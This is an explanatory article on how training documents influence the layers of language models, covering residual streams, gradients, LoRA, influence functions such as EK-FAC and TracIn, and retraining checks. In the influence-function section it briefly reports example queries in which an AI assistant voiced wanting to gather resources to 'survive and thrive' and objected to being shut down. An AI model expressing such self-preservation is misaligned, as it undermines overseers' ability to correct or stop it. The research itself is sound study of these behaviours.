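# How training data affects the layers of a neural network, and whether depth of learning can be measured

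## Layers, training signals and three meanings of depth

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer has many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers until the network's outputs come close to the examples in a dataset. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights. Training changes nearly all of these weights, but by different amounts that depend on the data.

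Researchers study how training data affects a network's layers partly to trace a model's behaviour back to particular documents, and partly to find out whether a model that gives right answers in some field has learned the field or only what right answers tend to look like. The second question is harder, and people usually phrase it as how deep the learning goes. "Deep" has at least three meanings in the research literature, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a layer does and how a training example affects it.

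### What a layer does

Most language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn revises these vectors. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every possible next token. Lower layers are those near the input, and upper layers are those near the output.

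Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, gives every position a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. In "The cake went into the oven at", attention carries information about "cake" and "oven" to the position of "at", where the model has to predict a temperature. The second part, a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. One common interpretation is that each hidden unit of the MLP detects a pattern and adds its own fixed vector when that pattern is present. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

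Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer *l* does this:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of every attention block and MLP. This running sum is called the residual stream, and viewing the transformer this way goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The final scores are, normalisation aside, a sum of contributions from individual layers, so researchers can split a prediction up by layer.

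The split can mislead, though, because a layer with a tiny direct contribution may still matter a great deal. The stream is also the only channel between components at different layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. So a change in layer 5 affects the output directly, through that layer's term in the sum, and indirectly, by altering the input to every later layer.

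Some recent models depart from the standard sum of layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the stream into several parallel vectors and mixes them between layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) covers a design in which each layer takes a learned, weighted selection of earlier outputs. Most of the evidence on training data and layers comes from models that use the standard sum.

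### How one training example reaches every layer

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A training step computes the gradient and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

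The computation runs backwards from the output, so one might expect the signal to fade before it gets to the lower layers. The running sum largely prevents that. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, gave the short derivation, for image classifiers. If each layer adds a function *F* to its input, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss at any lower layer *l* in terms of the gradient at the top layer *L*:

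$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

The 1 in the brackets carries the gradient from the top of the network straight down to layer *l*, whatever the weights in between. The other term carries the part that passes through the intermediate layers. When He and colleagues halved the signal on the direct path at every step, the error rate of a 110-layer classifier on a standard set of small images rose from 6.61% to above 20%.

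Backpropagation computes the gradient for a layer's weights by combining the signal arriving at that layer with the layer's local derivative. Every training example therefore produces a gradient matrix for every layer. A single sentence about cake changes all the layers at once, and no step in training assigns it to a particular layer.

The sizes of those changes do differ. *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2024) compared gradients for the same maths questions with bare answers and with detailed worked solutions. Bare answers produced larger gradients in the lower layers and big jumps in gradient size between neighbouring layers. For one type of attention matrix in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average jump was 17.32 with bare answers and 0.64 with detailed solutions. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, since longer Wikipedia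 passages did not make the gradients similarly even across layers. A follow-up, *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025), found that reasoning data also spreads its gradient over more independent directions than ordinary instruction data does.

Li and colleagues suggest that a large gradient indicates text far from what the model already predicts, which is closer to the opposite of deep learning. A random string can also be far from the model's predictions, so a large gradient alone does not show that deep learning has occurred.

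### Pretraining, fine-tuning, activations and probes

Language models get most of their training in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V4's two models, for instance, went through 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The loss in supervised fine-tuning has the same form as in pretraining, but typically counts only the response:

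$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p\,(\text{response token } j \mid \text{instruction, earlier response tokens})$$

Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight array in a model. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that only 2 of 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B were identical, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. The individual changes were small. Listing the layers that changed is therefore not very useful, because the list would nearly always include all of them.

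Many experiments use LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021), which reduces the number of weights to train. It freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank-2 correction trains roughly 49,000 numbers instead of about 151 million. Researchers choose which matrices to adapt, and this choice limits where learning can occur. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and kept the MLPs frozen, and in a set-up like that, the MLPs can't change, whatever the data.

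Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, such as the state of the residual stream after layer 20. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they can recover some piece of information. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a truth probe by fitting a logistic regression to layer 35 activations from a Llama model, using 200 true and false statements. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily recoverable form, but not that later layers use it.

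### Three meanings of "deep"

The oldest meaning of depth is layer position, or how far along a layer lies between the input and the output. The architecture determines this position, and "deep" has this meaning in "deep learning".

Depth can also refer to token positions in the model's output rather than to its layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call a trained behaviour shallow if training has mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this kind of depth token by token, up to position 128.

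Depth of integration is closest to the everyday meaning of depth. Slocum and colleagues call it "belief depth" and define it by three criteria. The model should use the content in related tasks, including indirectly related ones. The content should survive scrutiny and direct challenge. The model's internal representation of the content should resemble that of its genuine knowledge.

A change can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. For example, further training might lead a model to state that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues implanted this claim in a real model.

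If the relevant change sits in a few upper layers, it can still alter reasoning widely. The MLPs in those layers now push towards "450" whenever the residual stream carries signals for cake and for oven temperature. The lower layers supply those signals in many contexts, such as a recipe, a program for a smart oven, or a safety notice for a bakery. Once the model has written "450", that token becomes part of the input for the next prediction and passes through every layer. If the model then estimates a bakery's energy bill in writing, it will base the estimate on the wrong temperature.

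A change in the lower layers, near the input, could instead create a detector for one exact string, "professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to". When that string appears, the detector adds a signal that leads the model to output "450". With any other wording, the model outputs "350". The change only helps the model recite one sentence.

Output-token depth and integration can also vary independently. A model could recite a memorised page of several hundred tokens about hot ovens without using any of it elsewhere. It could also give one-token answers to fifty indirect questions, with every answer consistent with an oven temperature of 450°F.

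Both versions of the cake model are hypothetical. They show that layer position cannot define depth of integration, but experiments are needed to establish whether well-integrated knowledge tends to occupy certain layers in practice.

### Putting the question in testable form

Take two models with the same score on an exam in some domain. One has learned the domain in depth. The other relies on surface pattern matching, which means it gets answers right from features of the wording or format that would fail if those features changed. What would have to differ between them, in behaviour or inside the network? Some candidates:

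| Test | Learned in depth | Matched on surface patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question or change its format | The answer stays the same | The answer fails once the familiar cues are gone |
| Set a task that needs the content without naming it | The content shapes the result | The result looks as if the training had never happened |
| Challenge the answer over several turns | The model mostly keeps to it | The model drops it easily |
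| Apply a probe trained on other facts | The content looks like the model's other knowledge | The content looks different |
| Disable the internal component behind one answer | Related answers change as well | Only that answer changes |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model might stick to an answer only because it is rigid, or fail an indirect task because the task is hard. A consistent pattern across several tests would be stronger evidence.

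Correct answers alone can't show whether a model has learned a concept or only a verbal cue for it, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the next token, not on how it arrived at that probability. If the cue and the concept always occur together in the training data, a model that relies on the cue gets the same loss as one that relies on the concept. The two models also get the same score on any exam with the same regularity, however many questions it has. Telling them apart requires questions where only the cue or only the concept is present.

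Answers can also match for reasons that have little to do with lasting knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to treat facts listed in their prompt as true. They held to those facts more firmly than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but under repeated push-back they gave them up more easily than models fine-tuned on thousands of documents about a single fact. A short quiz could easily miss that difference.

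Comparing weights alone can also mislead, because two networks can compute the same function even when their weights look unrelated. Wang shuffled the 8,960 hidden units of one MLP in a small Qwen model and rearranged its matrices to match. The outputs stayed the same up to rounding error, but the similarity between those weights and the weights of the same MLP in the post-trained model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A measurement inside the network therefore needs some link to what the network does.

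Researchers have tried to supply that link in several ways:

- **Gradient estimates** split the estimated influence of a training document on an output into a part for each layer.
- **Retraining** removes the supposedly influential data and checks whether the model changes as the estimate predicted.
- **Studies of memorised text** look for the weights that let a model continue a training passage word for word.
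- **Probes and interventions on layers** test what information each layer carries, and whether later layers use it.
- **Comparisons of weights before and after fine-tuning** ask which layers change, and which of those changes the new behaviour depends on.
- **Comparisons of internal representations** ask whether post-training alters what a model represents or mainly how it answers.
- **Implanted facts**, such as the 450°F cake, let researchers test integration when they know exactly what the model learned and from which documents.
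- **Measures of how little it takes to produce or undo a behaviour** bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and post-training mainly selects format and style.
- **Tasks with a known correct solution** allow a direct check of whether a network has found that solution or a shortcut.

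## Splitting the influence of training documents by layer

Every training document produces a gradient at every layer, but the size of that gradient does not show whether the document affected a particular answer. An influence function estimates how the model's output would change if one training document had slightly more weight in training. With one further approximation, the estimate splits into a separate amount for each layer.

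*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) first applied the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Previously, the largest networks analysed this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

### From one document to one score

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. This takes a full training run for every document. Influence functions use calculus to estimate the difference without retraining.

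Write *θ* for all the model's weights, *J*(*θ*) for the average loss over the training data, and *θ*\* for the weights that minimise it. Now give one document *z* a small extra weight *ε*. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

and the minimum moves to a new point, *θ*\*(*ε*). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

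Differentiating with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The higher the curvature, the less a new document with a given gradient shifts the minimum. In a model with a single weight, for example, a document with gradient 6 shifts the minimum by −3*ε* if the curvature is 2, and by −0.5*ε* if the curvature is 12.

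The last step turns a change in weights into a change in output. Let *f*(*θ*) be the log-probability of some completion, such as "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". This prompt and completion together make up the query. By the chain rule, the influence of the document on the query is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*) = q^{\top} H^{-1} r$$

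where *q* is the gradient of the query's loss (the negative of the gradient of *f*) and *r* is the gradient of the document's loss. A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the completion more likely. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in their largest model. They concluded that the completions they studied came from the combined effect of many documents.

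The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training reaches it. But many different weight settings fit a language model's data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *H* may then have no inverse, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it with the Gauss-Newton matrix *G* and add a small constant *λ* to the diagonal to make the result invertible. The score then measures something narrower, namely how the finished model's output would change if its weights shifted to fit the document better while staying close to their present values and keeping the model's other predictions much the same.

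*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) explains that the curvature term gives less weight to directions in which a small change would strongly alter the model's predictions on other data. A document scores highly if it makes the completion more likely without changing the model's other predictions much. As *λ* grows, the curvature matters less, and the ranking approaches one based on gradient similarity alone.

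### Why the score becomes a sum over layers

The matrix *G* has a row and a column for every weight, so for 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies the matrix in two ways.

EK-FAC first treats different layers as independent. It sets to zero every entry of *G* that links a weight in one layer with a weight in another, which leaves a block for each layer along the diagonal. (Strictly, each weight matrix gets its own block, and researchers add up the blocks within a layer.)

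It then simplifies each block. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the activations *a* that enter the matrix, and the error signal *s* that comes back from the output. If *a* and *s* are statistically independent, the whole block factors into two much smaller matrices:

$$G_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}]$$

For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this factoring replaces a block of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC is called "eigenvalue-corrected" because it keeps the directions that the factoring gives but estimates the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

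The first simplification is the one that makes it possible to divide influence by layer. The inverse of a block-diagonal matrix is also block-diagonal, so the query gradient in layer 5 only ever multiplies the document gradient in layer 5. The score becomes a sum:

$$I_f(z) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} q_\ell^{\top}\,(G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\, r_\ell$$

Each term is the layer-wise influence of the document. The sum splits cleanly by layer because it omits terms that pair the query gradient in one layer with the document gradient in another. The full matrix would add these terms, and there would be no obvious way to assign them to a single layer.

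Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters by comparing its results with direct solutions to the narrower problem. EK-FAC matched the direct solutions better than plain gradient similarity did, and about as well as an older iterative method that takes far longer. This agreement supports the total scores, but it is weaker evidence for the individual layer terms, because errors in different layers can cancel in the total.

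### A worked example

For example, if a network has three layers with two weights each and the curvature is the identity matrix, the curvature leaves the gradients unchanged. Each layer's term is then the dot product of the query gradient and the document gradient for that layer.

| Layer | Query gradient | Document A | A's term | Document B | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
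| Middle | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Upper | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | −2 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **3** | | **3** |

The two documents have the same total influence, but it is distributed very differently across the layers. Document A helps the query in the lower and middle layers and hurts it in the upper layer. All of document B's influence is in the upper layer. B also has gradients in the other two layers, but they change weights that don't matter for this query.

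If the curvature of the upper layer rises to 3, meaning that the rest of the training data holds those weights more firmly in place, each upper-layer term shrinks to a third of its size. A's total becomes 1 + 4 − 0.67 = 4.33, and B's becomes 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. A now has more than four times the influence of B, although the documents and the query are the same. A layer profile therefore depends on the curvature estimate as well as on the texts. Expressing a profile in percentages is also risky when terms have opposite signs. In the first version of the example, A's middle layer contributes 4 to a total of 3, which is 133%.

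### Layer profiles in a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens from the pretraining data. They took the 500 most influential passages for each of 50 queries and split each passage's influence score by layer. In the largest model, the average influence was almost the same in the lower, middle and upper layers.

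Individual queries looked quite different from the average:

| Kind of query | Example | Layers with most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | The opening line of *Anna Karenina* | Upper |
| Simple fact | What water is composed of | Upper |
| Mathematics | A word problem about selling clips | Middle |
| Code | Completing a binary search function | Middle |
| Translation | An English passage into Mandarin | Middle |
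| Role-play | An assistant planning to make vast numbers of paperclips | Mostly middle, some lower and upper |

The pattern was roughly the same in the 810-million-parameter model, but less consistent. For the quotations, the most influential passages contained the quotation itself. Studies using other methods differ on which layers hold memorised text.

Because influence was spread so widely, Grosse and colleagues argued against the common shortcut of computing influence only for the last layer. Skipping layers at regular intervals seems to do less harm. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that scores from every fifth or sixth layer correlated above 0.9 with the fuller scores in almost all settings. The exceptions were medical data and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. So neighbouring layers often rank documents in similar ways, but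 less so in some specialised domains. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) compares options for choosing layers when computing all of them would take too much compute.

Grosse and colleagues also ranked documents using only one third of the layers at a time. To save computation, they re-ranked the 10,000 passages that had scored highest in the original search. One query was "Inflation is often measured using", with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". With only the upper layers, the top passage explained the Consumer Price Index in India. With only the lower layers, it was a report on the latest American figures for the same index. With only the middle layers, it was an article that covered economic indicators such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence but didn't mention the Consumer Price Index.

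In another query, an AI assistant was asked about its goals and said it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources in order to "survive and thrive". A search for influential training documents using only the upper layers found a management text about companies that "survive and thrive", and a search using the middle layers found an essay about a coffee-fetching robot that disables its own off switch. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the lower and upper layers stay close to the wording, while the middle layers pick up more abstract patterns.

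Model size made a similar difference. For the word problem about clips, a top passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that held up an elevator. One for the largest model contained worked arithmetic about how many friends each person in a group has. For a query in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the top 20 passages for the smallest model shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the query but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. The top passages for the largest model included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

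Translating queries gave a cleaner test because it removed most of the wording they shared with the training passages. Grosse and colleagues took the English passages that had the most influence on an English query and measured their influence on the same query in Korean and Turkish. This cross-language influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

### Word order and the separation of layers

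Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top passages for the query about the first American president nearly always gave the office before the name. They tested this with invented facts, which the model could not already know. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They wrote many artificial training sentences and calculated the influence each would have.

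Rewording a sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the office. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency did not change what remained. The remaining influence therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff", and the link between the person and the office contributed essentially nothing.

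Translation gave the same result. The query was an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation. A document of English sentences, each followed by a Mandarin version, had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order of each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, and a document with only the Mandarin had an influence of 0.020. If the Mandarin text accounts for 0.020, pairing it with English adds about 0.096 in the query's order and only 0.010 in the reverse order.

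Grosse and colleagues propose an explanation based on layer position. When a model reads "The first President of the United States was", its lower layers begin to process those words, and its upper layers then have to produce "George Washington". Training on a sentence with the same order changes how the lower layers process the office and how the upper layers produce the name, both of which are used to answer the query. Training on "George Washington was the first President" instead changes how the lower layers process the name and how the upper layers produce the office. Because the lower and upper layers have separate weights, getting better at reading a name does not directly improve the model's ability to produce it.

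This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the word order, not the layers. A more direct test would split the scores for both orders by layer and check whether the influence falls in the layers the explanation predicts. Grosse and colleagues also point out that they measured small changes around a finished model, and that a full training run might still connect the two directions.

The result bears on how deeply a model has integrated a fact. Someone who knows who the first president was can usually name the person when given the office, or the office when given the person. A model that had learned the fact in only one direction would fail when the question was reversed.

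### Whether middle layers hold abstract knowledge

Thematically related documents score highest when influence is measured in the middle layers, but there are several reasons to be careful about concluding that these layers hold abstract knowledge. Grosse and colleagues lean toward that conclusion when they say that layer-wise influence gives insight into where the network stores knowledge.

The structure of the gradient could produce much of the pattern by itself. With identity curvature, the contribution of one weight matrix, for one query token and one document token, is

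$$(a_q \cdot a_z)\,(s_q \cdot s_z)$$

The contribution is large when the two texts produce similar activations entering the matrix and similar error signals coming back. Close to the input, the activations still mostly reflect which words the model has just read, so documents that share those words score well. Close to the output, the error signal mostly reflects which word should come next, so documents that share the completion score well. In the middle layers, far from both ends, similarity can depend more on topic. This pattern could appear even if the middle weights stored nothing specific about inflation, because the activations that make two economics articles look alike come from the layers below.

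The inflation example also shows that a thematic match can prove little. The top-ranked article for the middle layers was about the right subject but did not contain the answer. It might well rank highly even for a model that had only learned to associate economic words with one another. If layer-wise influence did locate knowledge, simple facts would have to be stored in the upper layers, where their influence was greatest. Grosse and colleagues nevertheless present the results for the middle third as consistent with earlier work that placed factual knowledge in the middle layers.

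Influence also measures how much a layer would change if it received more of some kind of data, not how much it already contains. *LayerIF* (2025) adds up the positive influence in each layer and treats a high total as a sign that the layer is undertrained. On that view, high influence in the middle layers would mean that they still have the most to learn. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that for very common facts, fewer of the passages ranked most influential stated the fact. They suggest that this may be partly because the model learned such facts early and had only small gradients left for them at the end of training. A fact that a model knows thoroughly could therefore appear to have little influence in any layer.

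The profile may also depend on when in training researchers measure it, so a profile of the final model may not describe earlier stages. *ExPLAIND* (2025) tracked influence through the pretraining of the EuroLLM model. Around step 60,000, relative influence began to shift from the upper layers to the lower and middle layers. Influence also shifted from the MLPs towards attention.

Finally, documents can match a query in format rather than content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and a structured data format. After a correction for noise, gradients for different tasks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, while gradients for the same task in different kinds of format had a similarity near 0. The experiment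 used short answers and no curvature correction, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for pretraining documents. But worked solutions to mathematics problems can share both a method and a step-by-step layout, and a high score could come from either or both.

The safer conclusion is that training documents tend to act through the middle layers when they influence abilities more general than completing a fixed phrase. To test whether those layers store the relevant knowledge, researchers have to change them and see what the model can no longer do.

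### What the estimates leave out

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for the MLPs and treated the attention weights as fixed, so the even spread they found is only across MLPs. If a document taught the model which parts of a text to attend to, their results would miss most of that effect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends EK-FAC to the attention weights of particular components, including induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Chang and colleagues include every weight except the token embeddings.

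The 2023 study also covered only pretraining. Some of the completions came from an AI assistant that had gone through post-training, but the influence scores describe how pretraining documents made such a response possible, not why the finished assistant preferred it to another. The assistant's model was larger than any of the four that Grosse and colleagues analysed.

A harder limit to remove is that the method is local, treating the model's output as if it changed linearly with the weights. Some abilities depend on several weight matrices changing together. Induction heads, for example, need components in different layers to work together. Grosse and colleagues say their approach cannot capture the formation of such circuits. The problem is especially serious for layer profiles, because the block-diagonal approximation removes the terms that link one layer to another. If learning a domain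 in depth involves building new circuits across layers, layer-wise influence could miss the most important part of that learning.

The estimates can also be unstable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results. Neither EK-FAC nor the study's alternative method found convincing documents for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, although the search covered only 400 passages.

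### Larger searches and stricter checks

Later studies have searched more data and used more queries. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 80 queries for each model, half factual and half mathematical. Like Grosse and colleagues, they included only the MLPs. They took the query gradients from fine-tuned versions of the models and the document gradients from the base versions, so their results leave out the influence of the fine-tuning data.

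For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced one mathematical question also tended to influence others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the top documents often included code or formulas for calculating slopes. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation. They still think shared formatting explains some of the effect.

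This is more direct evidence about depth of learning than a layer profile. If the model had stored separate answers, a document that helped with one question would not help with the next. Influence that carries over to questions with new numbers suggests that the model has learned a procedure. The evidence covers only simple mathematics, and the documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so rare but important ones could be missing.

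Chang and colleagues used an influence method to search an entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, split into 365 million passages, for passages that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to more than 5,000 factual queries. They compared the method with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the relevant fact, but the passages from the influence method had more effect on the model. A single training step on one of them raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for the passages from BM25. Many influential passages mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. With larger models and longer training, the influential passages more often stated the fact itself.

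*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the analysis over the course of training, using saved versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Most of these studies rely at some point on a person or another model to judge whether the top documents look relevant. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often seemed unrelated to the query. They say it remains unclear whether that influence was an error or a real effect. Readers can usually find some connection between two texts, so judgements of relevance need an independent check.

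Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on small models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on the full text and a second without any sentence they could find that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They kept the queries that only the first model got right, for which the removed sentences should rank highly. On average, influence functions favoured the right sentences, but results varied widely between queries. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the top ten sentences for constructions like "There are few cars" contained the construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure in that model was at most 30%, though significantly higher in models trained on less text.

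Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. A person would probably call a sentence about Paris relevant to a question about the capital of France, but the sentence might only have made the word "Paris" more likely in general.

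## Testing layer-wise influence estimates by removing data and retraining

Researchers can check influence scores by deleting the examples they pick out and retraining the model, which avoids having to judge which texts look relevant. To test a single layer, they score every training example using only that layer's gradients, delete the lowest-scoring examples, retrain on the rest and measure the new model's accuracy. They then repeat this for the other layers. If the scores from layer 10 lead to a more accurate model than the scores from layer 30, layer 10's gradients were better for identifying harmful examples.

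Repeating a full pretraining run for each layer would take far too much compute, so most of these experiments fine-tune a model on a few thousand labelled examples. Researchers often mislabel some examples on purpose so that they know which ones the scores should identify. For example, they might flip 900 of 4,500 labels (20%) and later delete 1,350 examples (30%). Deleting at random would remove about 270 of the mislabelled examples, and 20% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. With perfect scores, the deleted examples would include all 900 mislabelled ones and 450 correctly labelled ones.

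### TracIn and DataInf

These experiments need a very large number of scores, so researchers mostly use cheaper methods than EK-FAC. TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example *z* and a test example *z′* at several saved points in training, called checkpoints, and adds up the results:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_c)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z',\theta_c)$$

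Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A step on *z* moves the weights by −*η* times the gradient of the loss on *z*. If we ignore curvature, as TracIn does, this changes the loss on *z′* by about −*η* times the dot product of the gradients for *z* and *z′*. A positive score therefore means that training on *z* lowers the loss on *z′*.

DataInf makes a rough correction for curvature. The exact correction averages a matrix over all the training examples and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each example's matrix and then averages the inverses, which is much faster but not equivalent. For the numbers 1 and 3, for example, the inverse of the average is 0.5, while the average of the inverses is about 0.67. The error is smaller when there are few trainable weights, so the method suits LoRA. Both TracIn and DataInf add up contributions from separate layers,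 so a researcher can use one layer's contribution alone.

### The argument for word embeddings

Researchers used to calculate influence mainly for the last layer, to save computation. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) recommended using the first layer instead, the word embeddings, which give each token its initial vector. Their main reason was what they call the cancellation effect. If half the training examples push a weight up and the other half push it down, the weight hardly moves, even though every example has a large gradient for it. Nearly every example then gets a large influence score, which makes it hard to pick out the ones that shaped the model.

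They measure the effect with a cancellation ratio for a group of weights *W*:

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i \eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

The numerator adds up the sizes of the updates from all the examples, and the denominator measures how far the weights moved. For a single weight, one step and a learning rate of 1, two examples with gradients 3 and 2 move the weight by 5, so the ratio is 5 / 5 = 1. Gradients of 5 and −4.9 move it by only 0.1, so the ratio is 9.9 / 0.1 = 99.

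In a small news-topic classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. The worst cases were the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. The model had only 102 biases, but their gradients added up to more than those of the roughly 21,000 other weights outside the embeddings.

Yeh and colleagues then tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a small version of the language model BERT to recognise toxic comments and chose 40 test comments. For each one, they deleted the 10 to 100 training examples that most favoured the right answer, retrained ten times and averaged the results. The model's score for the right answer fell by 0.100 on average when they chose the examples with TracIn on the embeddings, and by 0.013 when they used TracIn on the last layer. The gap was wider for news topics and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

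Influence estimates based on word embeddings can reflect context, even though the embeddings are close to the raw text. The gradient for an embedding comes back through every later layer, so it depends on the context of the word. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" in several sentence pairs. Their similarity was 0.34 when both sentences used "not" to say that someone disliked something, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Two texts get a score of zero unless they share a token, but texts with no ordinary words in common still share the markers for the start and end of the text, which also carry some information about context.

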